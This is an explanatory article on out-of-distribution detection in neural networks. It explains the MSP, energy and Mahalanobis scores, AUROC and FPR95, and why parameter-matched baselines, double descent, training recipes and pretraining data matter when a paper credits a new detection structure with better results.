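# Does a larger network help with out-of-distribution detection? Parameter-matched baselines as controls for architectural claims

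## Out-of-distribution detection and the problem of added size

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning model's training data did not cover. A classifier learns from examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. New inputs from the same source and classes as those examples are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other source or class are OOD. An ordinary classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, including OOD inputs. A detector checks for OOD inputs so that a person or a fallback system can handle them instead.

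Many proposed detectors add a second output branch, a decoder or several further networks to the original network. These additions bring new parameters, the numbers that training sets. When detection then improves, the design may be the reason, but a plain network of the same size might have improved just as much.

Out-of-distribution detection matters in medicine. The study *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* gave a melanoma classifier pictures of actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis, two kinds of skin lesion absent from its training data. The classifier labelled them "melanoma" or "benign" about as confidently as it labelled real melanomas. A confident "benign" may therefore falsely reassure a patient whose lesion fits neither class.

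### New classes and shifted images

The term "OOD input" covers both semantic shift, where new classes appear, and covariate shift, where known classes change in appearance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives an example of each. A traffic-sign detector built for the European market may encounter a Chinese sign that it has no class for, which is semantic shift. A vision model trained on daytime images may be used at night, which is covariate shift. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs p(x) but leaves p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, unchanged.

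Researchers further divide new classes by difficulty into near-OOD, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD, which do not. In the widely used benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat photographs of other objects as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They treat handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. For the much larger ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they could not separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the test sets by how well detectors performed on them. *COOkeD* (2025) points out that far-OOD sets also tend to differ from the training images in style and source, which makes them easier to detect.

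Studies disagree about whether shifted images of known classes count as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as ID, so a detector that flags it is wrong. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, count a photograph of a familiar lesion type with an ink mark on the skin as OOD, because such marks degrade the classifier's performance. Both positions are defensible, but a detector that does well under one can do badly under the other. When Zhang and colleagues added shifted images to the ID side of their ImageNet test, the simplest detector's near-OOD score fell from 76.02 to 60.79, on a scale where 50 is chance.

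Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate the effect of new classes from that of covariate shift. They selected 31,807 images from 637 new classes in the collection that ImageNet came from, so that little besides the class would differ, and ran nine detection methods on 13 network architectures. The newer methods were more sensitive to covariate shift than to new classes, and on ImageNet-OOD they gained very little over the simplest baseline. In one case, zooming in slightly on a picture of an ostrich left the predicted class unchanged but lowered the picture's rank under two modern scores by almost 40%. A reported improvement in "OOD detection" may therefore come from greater sensitivity to changes in the image, such as those from a different camera, rather than from better detection of new classes.

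### Three detection scores

A detection score is a number computed for each input and compared with a threshold to determine whether the input counts as OOD. In a classifier with K classes, the second-to-last layer turns an input x into a list of features h(x), and the last layer turns those features into K raw class scores f_1(x) to f_K(x), called logits.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

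MSP(x) = max_k exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

A low maximum softmax probability suggests that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). This probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a value of 91%. But Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD inputs tend to score lower than in-distribution inputs, and detection only needs that difference in ranking.

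The softmax throws away the overall level of the logits. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) differ by a constant 5, and both give an MSP of 0.9995. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the level by using the energy:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

The constant T is the temperature. At T = 1, the two sets of logits have energies of about −10 and −5, and the higher energy suggests an out-of-distribution input. Liu and colleagues compare a real CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number from outside the training data. Their MSPs are 1.00 and 0.99, and their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. At T = 1, the logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two signals partly cancel in the MSP.

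The Mahalanobis score works on the features instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of the training images in each class c to get a class mean μ_c, and compute one covariance matrix S for all classes together, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that variation:

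M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. The same 2 units along the second give 4/0.25 = 16, which is far more suspicious because training images vary little in that direction.

None of these formulas measures whether an input came from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in detail. MSP and energy reflect how the logits fall among the known classes, and Mahalanobis reflects distance in a feature space learned for another purpose. In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score did barely better than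 chance. A detection result therefore always depends on the network's features, and anything that changes those features, including size, can change the result without any new idea about detection.

### AUROC and FPR95 on 25 photographs

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier receives 20 photographs of cats and dogs and 5 of foxes, and MSP is the detection score.

| Photographs | MSP |
|---|---|
| 20 cats and dogs (ID) | sixteen at 0.90 or above, then 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 |
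| 5 foxes (OOD) | 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. It needs no threshold, and a score no better than chance would get 50%. Pairing each of the 20 ID photographs with each of the 5 foxes gives 100 pairs. The fox at 0.50 scores below all 20 cats and dogs, the fox at 0.60 below 19 of them, and the others below 18, 17 and 16. So 90 of the 100 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 90%.

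FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A threshold of 0.65 accepts 19 of the 20 cats and dogs. It also accepts three foxes (0.70, 0.80 and 0.88), so the FPR95 is 60%.

AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts, so a paper that reports only one leaves out useful information. If one dog's score rises from 0.65 to 0.72, only one more pair is ordered correctly, and AUROC goes from 90% to 91%. But the threshold can now rise to 0.72, where only two foxes pass, and FPR95 drops from 60% to 40%. On a CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy and cut the average FPR95 from 51.04 to 33.01, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.90 to 91.88. On house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48.49 to 35.59, but AUROC worsened from 91.89 to 90.96.

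FPR95 is also easy to misread because papers define it in two ways. Liu and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, which gives the meaning above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. With the 25 photographs, catching at least 95% of the five foxes means catching all five, which also flags four of the 20 cats and dogs. FPR95 is then 20% instead of 60% for the same classifier. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

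### A gain with two possible causes

A detection structure is the component or arrangement that a paper credits with better OOD detection. Some proposals add parameters to a network, but MSP and energy do not, so size cannot explain a difference between those two when they are compared on the same network.

Hendrycks and Gimpel gave an early example in the paper that introduced MSP. They extended a speech classifier with a decoder, which learns to reconstruct the input, and what they call an abnormality module, further layers that output how normal the input is. Average AUROC rose from 80 with MSP to 97, on distortions that differed from the ones used in training. But the new system had more layers than the plain classifier, and its added layers had also trained on artificially noised speech. The paper reports no network of equal size without the module. The comparison shows that the baseline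 could be beaten, which was its purpose, but not whether the gain came from the reconstruction, the extra layers or the noised examples.

Suppose a base network, the model before the detection structure is added, has 10 million parameters and scores 80 AUROC. With the detection structure, the network scores 84, but it also has 12 million parameters and so more capacity, the range of functions a model can fit. Parameter count is the usual but imperfect proxy for capacity.

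The remedy is a third arm: a parameter-matched baseline, a network without the detection structure but with the same 12 million parameters. Suppose it scores 83. Then

- size accounts for 83 − 80 = 3 points
- the structure accounts for 84 − 83 = 1 point.

If the matched baseline had stayed at 80, the structure would account for all four points of improvement. If it had reached 85, enlarging the network would have been a better use of the 2 million parameters than adding the structure.

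The two differences always add up to the total gain because the matched baseline's score cancels out, so the sum alone does not show that "3 for size, 1 for structure" correctly describes the causes. For one thing, the subtraction measures the value of the structure only in a network that is already large. We can test the structure in a smaller network by keeping it and shrinking the rest of the model until the total is back to 10 million parameters. Suppose this fourth network scores 82.

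| | 10 million parameters | 12 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Without the structure | 80 | 83 |
| With the structure | 82 | 84 |

The structure adds 2 points in the smaller network but only 1 in the larger one. Both figures are correct. The effects of size and structure overlap here, perhaps because both improve the same features, and there is no natural way to assign the overlap to one or the other. The three-arm subtraction assumes either that the structure adds the same amount at both sizes, as it would if the effects were additive, or that only the larger size matters to the reader.

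The measured effect of size also depends on where the 2 million extra parameters are added in the matched baseline. All the networks must have the same training data and equally careful tuning, and the gap between arms must exceed the variation between training runs. In the CIFAR-10 near-OOD results of Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation across three training runs was 0.25 points for MSP and 2.40 for Mahalanobis. A one-point gain attributed to the structure might therefore hold up in a rerun with MSP, but it would be very weak evidence with Mahalanobis.

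### The same worry across machine learning

Doubts about the source of a gain predate most of this literature and are not specific to it. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed the failure to identify the sources of empirical gains among four common faults of the field. They suspected that peer review encourages this fault, since reviewers reward technical novelty and a new architecture looks more novel than a well-tuned old one. The usual remedy is an ablation, which removes a component and measures how much performance drops. This is not enough for a component that carries parameters, because removing it also shrinks the network, so the ablation repeats the comparison of 84 with 80.

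One of their examples is *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), which re-examined two newer designs with better published results than the LSTM, a standard recurrent network from 1997. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a common test set, the published figures were 78.4 for an earlier LSTM with 24 million parameters, 65.4 for a Recurrent Highway Network of the same size, and 62.4 for a design found by automated search, with 54 million parameters. Melis and colleagues gave every design the same parameter budget and the same automated tuning. With 10 million parameters each, the LSTM reached 59.6, the searched design 62.7 and the highway network 63.5. They estimated that a gap of 1.0 is enough to be reliable. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but they thought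 it more likely that the newer designs had originally been tuned more than the LSTM.

Matching the sizes would not have exposed this, since the highway network and the old LSTM both had 24 million parameters in the published comparison. The same can happen with a matched baseline for OOD detection. If careless tuning leaves the baseline at 81 instead of 83, the structure appears to add 3 points instead of 1, and the experiment still looks controlled.

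OOD detection can produce such errors in its own ways. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) finds that the usual protocol gives higher detection rates than holding the OOD dataset out, and attributes the difference to detectors that recognize which dataset an image came from. The inflation appeared on all 11 ImageNet networks in the study at every detector capacity above the smallest tried. A parameter-matched baseline does not control for this kind of leak, because the leak may raise the scores of both large networks, and the baseline's gain would then be mistaken for an effect of size.

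## What size alone does to detection

Making a network larger usually improves OOD detection somewhat, if the extra parameters also make the classifier more accurate on the classes it knows. Exceptions depend on the detection score, the training data and how close the network is to the smallest size that can memorise its training set. The best evidence comes from studies that train one kind of network at several sizes, because two published networks of different sizes usually differ in many other ways.

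### Size sweeps from 2019 and 2022

*Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) reports an early sweep over network size, using ResNets, a common family of convolutional image classifiers. A ResNet's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of filters, or small pattern detectors, in each layer. The sweep varied the depth from 10 to 152 layers with the width fixed at 64 filters, then varied the width from 16 to 128 filters with the depth fixed at 18 layers. Widening a network adds parameters quickly, because a layer that turns k channels into k channels through 3×3 filters has 9k² parameters. Going from 16 to 128 filters therefore gives such a layer 64 times as many.

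Each network learned 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The OOD inputs were images from the other 500 classes or photographs of scenes from a separate dataset. AUROC rose with depth and width and largely followed accuracy. Two networks of different depths but similar accuracy detected OOD inputs about equally well.

Roady and colleagues had reason to check whether size harms detection, because earlier work with the same range of sizes had found that larger ResNets are worse calibrated, meaning their probabilities are a poorer guide to how often they are right. Detection did not suffer in the same way, which is possible because detection only needs the scores to be ranked correctly.

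Their main experiments show that detection can closely follow accuracy even when network size is fixed. A ResNet-18 reached 78.04% accuracy on 500 ImageNet classes, and another reached only 55.06% on 217 classes of scenes. With MSP, the AUROC on held-out classes from the same dataset was 78.5 for the first network and 58.9 for the second. With the Mahalanobis score, it was slightly higher for the second network, at 71.4 compared with 68.9. The two datasets differ in more than difficulty, but the contrast suggests that detection follows accuracy mainly when the score is computed from the logits.

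Three years later, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reported less consistent results from a larger study, which tested nine detectors on 45 public classifiers and eight datasets. The paper argued that a detector should reject every image that the classifier gets wrong, including misclassified images of known classes. Its measure, DER99, is the share of test images on which the detector makes the wrong decision when the threshold is set to pass 99% of correctly classified training images, so lower is better.

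Detection error, measured by DER99, did not consistently rise or fall with network capacity. With ViM, a score that combines features and logits, ResNet-101 had an error 6.67 points lower than the smaller ResNet-50 and 1.92 points lower than the larger ResNet-152. GradNorm, which uses gradients, did worse on larger versions of DenseNet, another convolutional network. KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space, gave a mixed result on four sizes of Swin, a transformer that processes an image as patches. The three larger versions all beat the smallest, but Swin-B did worse than the smaller Swin-S.

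Some of these reversals may be noise. Zhu and colleagues used one set of published weights per network, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. The gap of 1.92 points could disappear on retraining, though the gap of 6.67 points is less likely to.

Across all 45 classifiers, more accurate networks still tended to have lower detection error. The most accurate, the vision transformer ViT-L16, also had the best detection. Part of this relation comes from the measure, DER99. Four of the eight test sets contain known classes, and on those sets DER99 counts a misclassified image as an error if the detector accepts it. On these sets, a detector that accepts every image would have an error of 24% with a 76% accurate classifier and 15% with an 85% accurate one, even though it is equally useless with both.

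### Double descent

The size of the training set is a more systematic reason why a larger network may do worse. In *double descent*, test error falls as parameters are added, then rises, then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that training error is typically close to zero near the start of the second descent. The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model can just fit every training example. Models below it are called underparameterized, and those above it overparameterized. Double descent predates modern deep learning and also occurs in linear models.

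A model with a single weight shows where the rise comes from. Suppose the true weight is w and the model is trained on one example with input x and target xw + ε, where ε is noise. The model fits that example exactly when its weight is w + ε/x, so with x = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the fitted weight is off by 5. If x comes from a standard normal distribution, values near zero are common enough to make the average squared error of the weight infinite.

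More examples reduce the error caused by noise. With one weight and n examples, least squares divides by the sum of n squared inputs, which is rarely near zero. The average squared error is then σ²/(n − 2), where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is at least 3. With only one example, more weights also reduce the error from noise. Many settings of p weights fit the example exactly, and the one with the smallest weights divides by the sum of p squared inputs. The part of its squared error due to noise averages σ²/(p − 2). Noise adds the most error when the number of weights and the number of examples are about equal.

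### The expected OOD risk

Whether OOD detection follows the same curve is the question of Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They study post-hoc detectors, which work on an already trained network and leave it unchanged. Their theory starts from a classifier f̂ that separates two classes and gives an output between 0 and 1. They compare it with an ideal classifier f_OOD, which behaves like the best possible classifier on ID inputs and answers close to 0.5 on OOD inputs. The expected OOD risk is the average squared difference between the two on both kinds of input:

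R_OOD(f̂) = E_ID[(f̂(x) − f_OOD(x))²] + E_OOD[(f̂(x) − f_OOD(x))²]

The first term is large if the classifier is wrong or unsure about familiar inputs, and the second is large if the classifier is confident about unfamiliar ones. For an OOD input whose ideal output is 0.5, an output of 0.9 contributes 0.16 to the average in the second term, and an output of 0.6 contributes 0.01.

The inputs in the model have d independent features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The true logit is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The classifier sees only p of the d features and fits the logits by least squares on n examples. When more than one set of weights fits exactly, it takes the smallest. Ben Ammar and colleagues derive that the average risk lies between two fixed multiples of a quantity g:

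- For p ≤ n − 2: g = p/(n − p − 1) · (B + σ²) + B
- For p between n − 1 and n + 1: g is infinite
- For p ≥ n + 2: g = (1 − n/p) · A + n/(p − n − 1) · (B + σ²) + B

A is the sum of the squared ideal weights on the features that the classifier uses, and B is the same sum for the features it leaves out. B appears on its own because the classifier misses that part of the signal, and again next to σ² because variation from the missing features acts like noise. The fraction in front of B + σ² is the amplification from the one-weight example, and it grows without bound as p approaches n from either side. The term (1 − n/p) · A is there because n examples can determine only n of p directions, so a larger p leaves more of the signal undetermined.

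Under the formula, neither large nor small models have a general advantage. The table uses n = 100 examples, noise of variance 0.1, and 1,000 features whose squared ideal weights add up to 1. It gives g when the first 20 features carry the whole signal, and when all 1,000 carry an equal share.

| Features used (p) | Signal in the first 20 | Signal spread over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 1.25 |
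| 50 | 0.10 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 11.01 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 1.20 | 11.90 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Both columns peak at 100 features. If 20 features carry the signal, the smallest model is by far the best, and the second descent never gets close to its value. If the signal is spread out, the largest model has the lowest value in the table.

The OOD risk cannot actually be infinite. A classifier whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 cannot have a squared difference above 1 on any input, so its OOD risk cannot exceed 2, and the theorem's lower bound cannot hold near the threshold. The error in the fitted weights, however, grows without limit. Very large weights push most outputs close to 0 or 1, for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, which would produce a high but finite peak. Ben Ammar and colleagues found a finite peak near the threshold when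 they simulated a related model, a linear classifier on random features.

### Image classifiers from width 1 to 128

The same paper then trained real networks at many widths, using a small convolutional network (CNN) with four blocks, a ResNet-18, a vision transformer (ViT) and a Swin transformer. The width k ranged from 1 to 128, while the depth stayed constant. A standard ResNet-18 has k = 64. The convolutional networks trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, so that every width had time to converge. Each experiment ran five times. The training data had 20% of its labels randomly swapped to make double descent visible, but the test labels were clean.

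All four architectures showed double descent in detection when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, as the OOD set. This happened with scores that use logits, either alone or combined with features. Scores based only on features, such as Mahalanobis, sometimes showed no second descent. The peak also moved somewhat between detectors and OOD datasets, so the worst size for a network depends on the test.

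Past the peak, the larger network was not always better. The table compares AUROC on CIFAR-100 at the best width below the threshold and at the largest width.

| Network | MSP, small | MSP, largest | Energy, small | Energy, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 74.33 | 72.68 | 70.78 | 70.24 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.21 | 75.37 | 67.58 | 73.61 |
| Swin | 61.89 | 65.44 | 55.52 | 66.92 |
| ViT | 65.18 | 62.96 | 63.08 | 66.79 |

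The larger versions of the ResNet and the Swin transformer did better than the smaller ones with both MSP and energy. For the CNN, the difference with energy was within the variation between runs, and the smaller version did better with MSP. Photographs of scenes, another OOD set, showed a much larger drop for the CNN, from an AUROC of 72.98 for the smaller version to 60.13 for the larger one, with the largest logit as the score.

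Enlarging the ViT lowered detection performance by about 2 points with MSP and raised it by nearly 4 with energy, on the same pair of sizes and the same test. The effect of size therefore depends on the score, and there is no single value to subtract from a paper's gain. If a new detection structure uses energy and its matched baseline uses MSP, the comparison mixes the effect of the structure with a difference in how the two scores respond to size.

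### Neural collapse as a guide to size

Ben Ammar and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether the small or the large version of a network would detect better. They used neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to draw the features of each class together around the class mean. Their measure is

NC1 = Tr[Σ_W Σ_B⁺] / C

Here Σ_W measures how much features vary within classes, Σ_B measures how much the class means vary, and C is the number of classes. Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which exists even when Σ_B has no inverse. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature and two classes, a within-class variance of 1 and a between-class variance of 4 give NC1 = (1/4)/2 = 0.125. Lower values mean tighter, better separated classes.

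The criterion divides the NC1 of the best small network by that of the large one. A ratio above 1 means that the larger network has tighter classes, and the criterion then predicts that it will be the better detector. The natural alternative is to divide the large network's accuracy by the small one's, where a ratio above 1 also favours the larger network.

| Network | NC1 ratio | Accuracy ratio | Detectors that improved with size on CIFAR-100 |
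|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1 of 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 7 of 7 |
| Swin | 1.70 | 1.07 | 7 of 7 |
| ViT | 2.32 | 0.89 | 6 of 7 |

The NC1 ratio correctly predicts whether the larger network is the better detector for all four architectures. The accuracy ratio does so for three, so only the ViT gives a reason to prefer NC1. The large ViT was less accurate than the small one but detected better with six of the seven scores. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* independently supports the general idea. It finds that stronger collapse improves OOD detection but produces features that generalise less well to new data.

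NC1 needs no OOD examples, so a researcher can compute it on the training data and choose a size without looking at the test that will decide the comparison. However, both sizes have to be trained first, and the ratio doesn't cover the widths in between, where the peak lies.

### A control that lands on the peak

Double descent can make a parameter-matched baseline misleading. Suppose that a base network scores 80 AUROC and that a version with a new detection structure scores 84. The researcher widens the base network until it has as many parameters as the structured one, and the widened network scores 76. Subtracting the scores attributes −4 points to size and +8 to the structure, so the structure seems to more than make up for the harm done by size. But if the widened network is at the interpolation threshold, almost any other network would have beaten it. A slightly larger control might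 have scored 83, leaving the structure a gain of only 1 point.

Two networks with the same parameter count can be at different distances from the peak. The extra parameters of a detection structure may sit in a separate branch that does not help to fit the class labels. The classifier then stays at its original size, well below the threshold, while the control uses the same number of extra parameters to fit labels and moves up to the threshold. In the first column of the risk table, going from 50 to 90 features raises g from 0.10 to 1.00. An ensemble also avoids the peak because each member keeps its original size.

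The parameter count alone does not determine where the peak occurs in a deep network. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) uses effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with roughly zero error. The peak is expected where that number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training or weaker regularisation raises the effective complexity without adding parameters, so the same network can fall on either side of the peak depending on the training schedule.

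A simple check is to look at the control's training error. If it only just reaches zero at the end of training, the control is in the size range where detection scores can dip. Training a smaller and a larger control as well will show whether its score is a local low point. Because the low point moves between detectors and OOD datasets, the two extra sizes should be well apart, perhaps half and twice the matched width.

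How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Ben Ammar and colleagues used noisy labels and very long training to make the effect visible. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, possibly because practices such as early stopping remove it. The sweep by Roady and colleagues also shows no dip, and a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 is already past the threshold, so widening it moves it further from the peak. The risk is greatest for small networks trained for a long time on unreliable labels, so checking for the effect matters more when adding a few layers to a compact medical classifier than when comparing large ImageNet models.

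### Fifty-six recipes for one ResNet-50

Detection followed accuracy in the 2019 sweep, but *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives strong reason to doubt that networks of equal accuracy can be compared without regard to size. The paper tests 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets, using 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Architecture, parameter count and training images were the same throughout, so size cannot explain any difference between the networks.

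The recipes included ways of altering the training images, longer and more elaborate training schedules, and adversarial training, in which a network learns from images changed slightly to fool it. The OOD sets ranged from photographs of similar objects to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

Up to the 76.19% accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, more accurate networks tended to be better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.082, which is so close to zero that it is better read as no relation than as a real decline. Over all the networks together, it was 0.04.

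Even the rise below the baseline comes mostly from networks that had gone through adversarial training. With strong adversarial training, accuracy fell from 75.90% to 62.86% and average AUROC from 88.90 to 79.85. This shows that damaging a classifier can also damage detection, but it gives little reason to expect that improving a good classifier will help.

The detectors responded very differently to the more accurate networks. ReAct and SCALE, which modify a network's internal activations before computing a score, performed much worse on them. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, performed almost as well as it had on the less accurate ones. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the declines to training recipes that blend images or regularise heavily. These recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logit, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more, and detectors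 developed on ordinary networks lose the pattern they rely on. The pairing of network and detector explained 21.05% of the variance in AUROC, far more than either explained alone.

They also measured something that helps to explain why accuracy and detection so often rise together. For MSP, the AUROC against OOD inputs was 90.72 when the ID inputs were images that the classifier got right, but only 67.70 when they were images that it got wrong. The overall AUROC is the average of these two values, weighted by accuracy:

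AUROC = accuracy × AUROC_correct + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC_incorrect

At 76% accuracy this gives 0.76 × 90.72 + 0.24 × 67.70 = 85.2, and at 85% accuracy it gives 87.3. MSP thus gains about 2 points if the classifier makes fewer mistakes on familiar images, even if its response to unfamiliar ones is unchanged. For GRAM the two values are 89.67 and 89.66, so the same rise in accuracy adds nothing.

A larger matched baseline can improve its AUROC in the same way. If it is more accurate than the base network and uses MSP, some of its improvement may have little to do with OOD inputs. The gain still belongs in the comparison because it is real and caused by size. But to judge whether size makes a network better at detecting new classes, a reader also needs the AUROC computed with only the correctly classified ID images.

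The results of Roady and colleagues and Krumpl and colleagues are compatible because accuracy rose for different reasons. The networks grew under one training recipe in the 2019 sweep, while the recipe changed at one network size in the 2026 study. The same accuracy gain can therefore mean something different for detection depending on whether it comes from more parameters or better training, so the training recipe is at least as important for a matched baseline as the parameter count.

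The main limitation is that the 56 networks share one convolutional architecture. A preliminary check on vision transformers supported the main findings, but the same detectors may not be robust on them.

### Pretraining data in public models

Most people who compare network sizes download a small and a large public model and run the same detector on both. The larger model was often trained on more data as well, so its advantage may come from the extra data.

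Zhu and colleagues tested detectors on iNaturalist, using photographs of plants and animals from classes outside ImageNet. Every image there is OOD, so DER99 is the share of images that the detector wrongly accepts. With the Mahalanobis score, ResNet-50 accepted 99.11% of them and the vision transformer ViT-B16 accepted 1.18%. ViT-B16 has more than three times as many parameters, but it also has a different architecture, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

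A third network, the older convolutional design VGG19, has roughly 144 million parameters against about 86 million for ViT-B16, yet it accepted 99.99% of the images. The cause must therefore be something other than parameter count, such as the architecture, the training recipe or the data. Public weights for large vision transformers often come from pretraining on a broad image collection, followed by a final stage on ImageNet. The published comparison cannot separate the effect of that pretraining from the effects of the other factors.

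Pretraining can raise a detection score in two ways. It can give the network richer features, such as ones that separate dogs from cats, which improves detection, although the benefit comes from the data. The score can also rise because the pretraining set contained the supposedly unfamiliar classes, which is not an improvement in detection. For example, a network pretrained on the whole collection behind ImageNet has already learned the classes in ImageNet-OOD, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it.

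Krumpl and colleagues studied only networks trained on ImageNet alone to avoid this contamination. They also criticise earlier reports of a link between accuracy and detection because those studies varied architecture and capacity at the same time. Such comparisons are unstable, as the findings on transformers illustrate. ViT-L16 was the best detector among the 45 classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' study, but Krumpl and colleagues note that vision transformers often detect worse than convolutional networks despite their higher accuracy. They suggest that existing detectors were implicitly tuned to convolutional networks.

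Whether a larger transformer is better may depend on the amount of training data. When Ben Ammar and colleagues trained ViTs of different widths on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the largest had only 0.89 times the accuracy of the best small one. Among the public models, the large ViT was the most accurate. This fits the view that large transformers need large datasets to benefit from their size, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two studies also differ in image size, training and label noise.

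To separate the effect of size from that of pretraining data, a researcher needs to test a small and a large network, each with and without the same pretraining. If the large network is better only when pretrained, the data are at least part of the cause. Where retraining takes too much compute, the next best choice is to compare models of different sizes from one developer, all pretrained on the same documented dataset, using OOD classes that were not in that dataset. The same problem arises with guard models for language models, because larger guard models may be built on language models that were trained differently.

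### When size helps, does nothing or hurts

Size is most likely to help when the base network is still too small for its task, and enlarging it under the same recipe raises accuracy and draws the classes closer together. This is true of the ResNets in both size sweeps. Logit-based scores benefit most directly, partly because they separate misclassified ID images poorly from OOD ones, and a more accurate network misclassifies fewer images. A paper that adds a structure to a network that is still too small and reports a gain of a few points therefore badly needs a parameter-matched baseline.

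Once accuracy has levelled off, a larger network should change detection little, as with the ResNets of different depths but similar accuracy. The small CNN with energy also showed this on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC stayed at about 70 between the best small width and the largest. In such cases, it is unsurprising for a parameter-matched baseline to score the same as the base network.

Increasing size can hurt detection near the interpolation threshold, especially with noisy labels and long training. It can also hurt well beyond the threshold if the larger network overfits, as the ViT did with MSP. When a matched baseline scores below the base network, researchers should check its training error and neighbouring sizes before crediting the structure with the difference.

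## Choosing what to match: parameters, computation or accuracy

A parameter-matched baseline has as many parameters as the structured network, but the two may still differ widely in computation, memory or accuracy. The choice of what to match can decide the result. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compared ordinary language models with looped ones, which pass their input through the same block of layers several times. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with 1 billion. It would therefore beat an ordinary model with the same number of parameters but lose to one trained with the same amount of computation.

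### What a detection structure adds

A model's total parameter count includes every weight it stores, while its trainable count includes only the weights that training may change. Suppose a detector consists of a frozen network with 100 million parameters and a new trainable head with 1 million. It has 1 million trainable parameters but needs all 101 million to score an image. Active parameters are those used to process one input. A mixture-of-experts model has fewer active parameters than total parameters because it sends each input through only a few of its expert blocks.

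Papers also differ in which parameters they count. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing language-model architectures, lists a small model with 93 million parameters excluding the input embedding (the table that turns word fragments into vectors) and 144 million including it.

Operations per input measure the computation needed to run a network. Some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two, so published figures for the same network can differ by a factor of 2. For a language model with N parameters, Schwethelm and colleagues use the standard estimates of 2N operations to process a word fragment and 6N to train on it. Training computation also grows with the number of examples processed, so training for twice as many epochs doubles it without changing the network's size.

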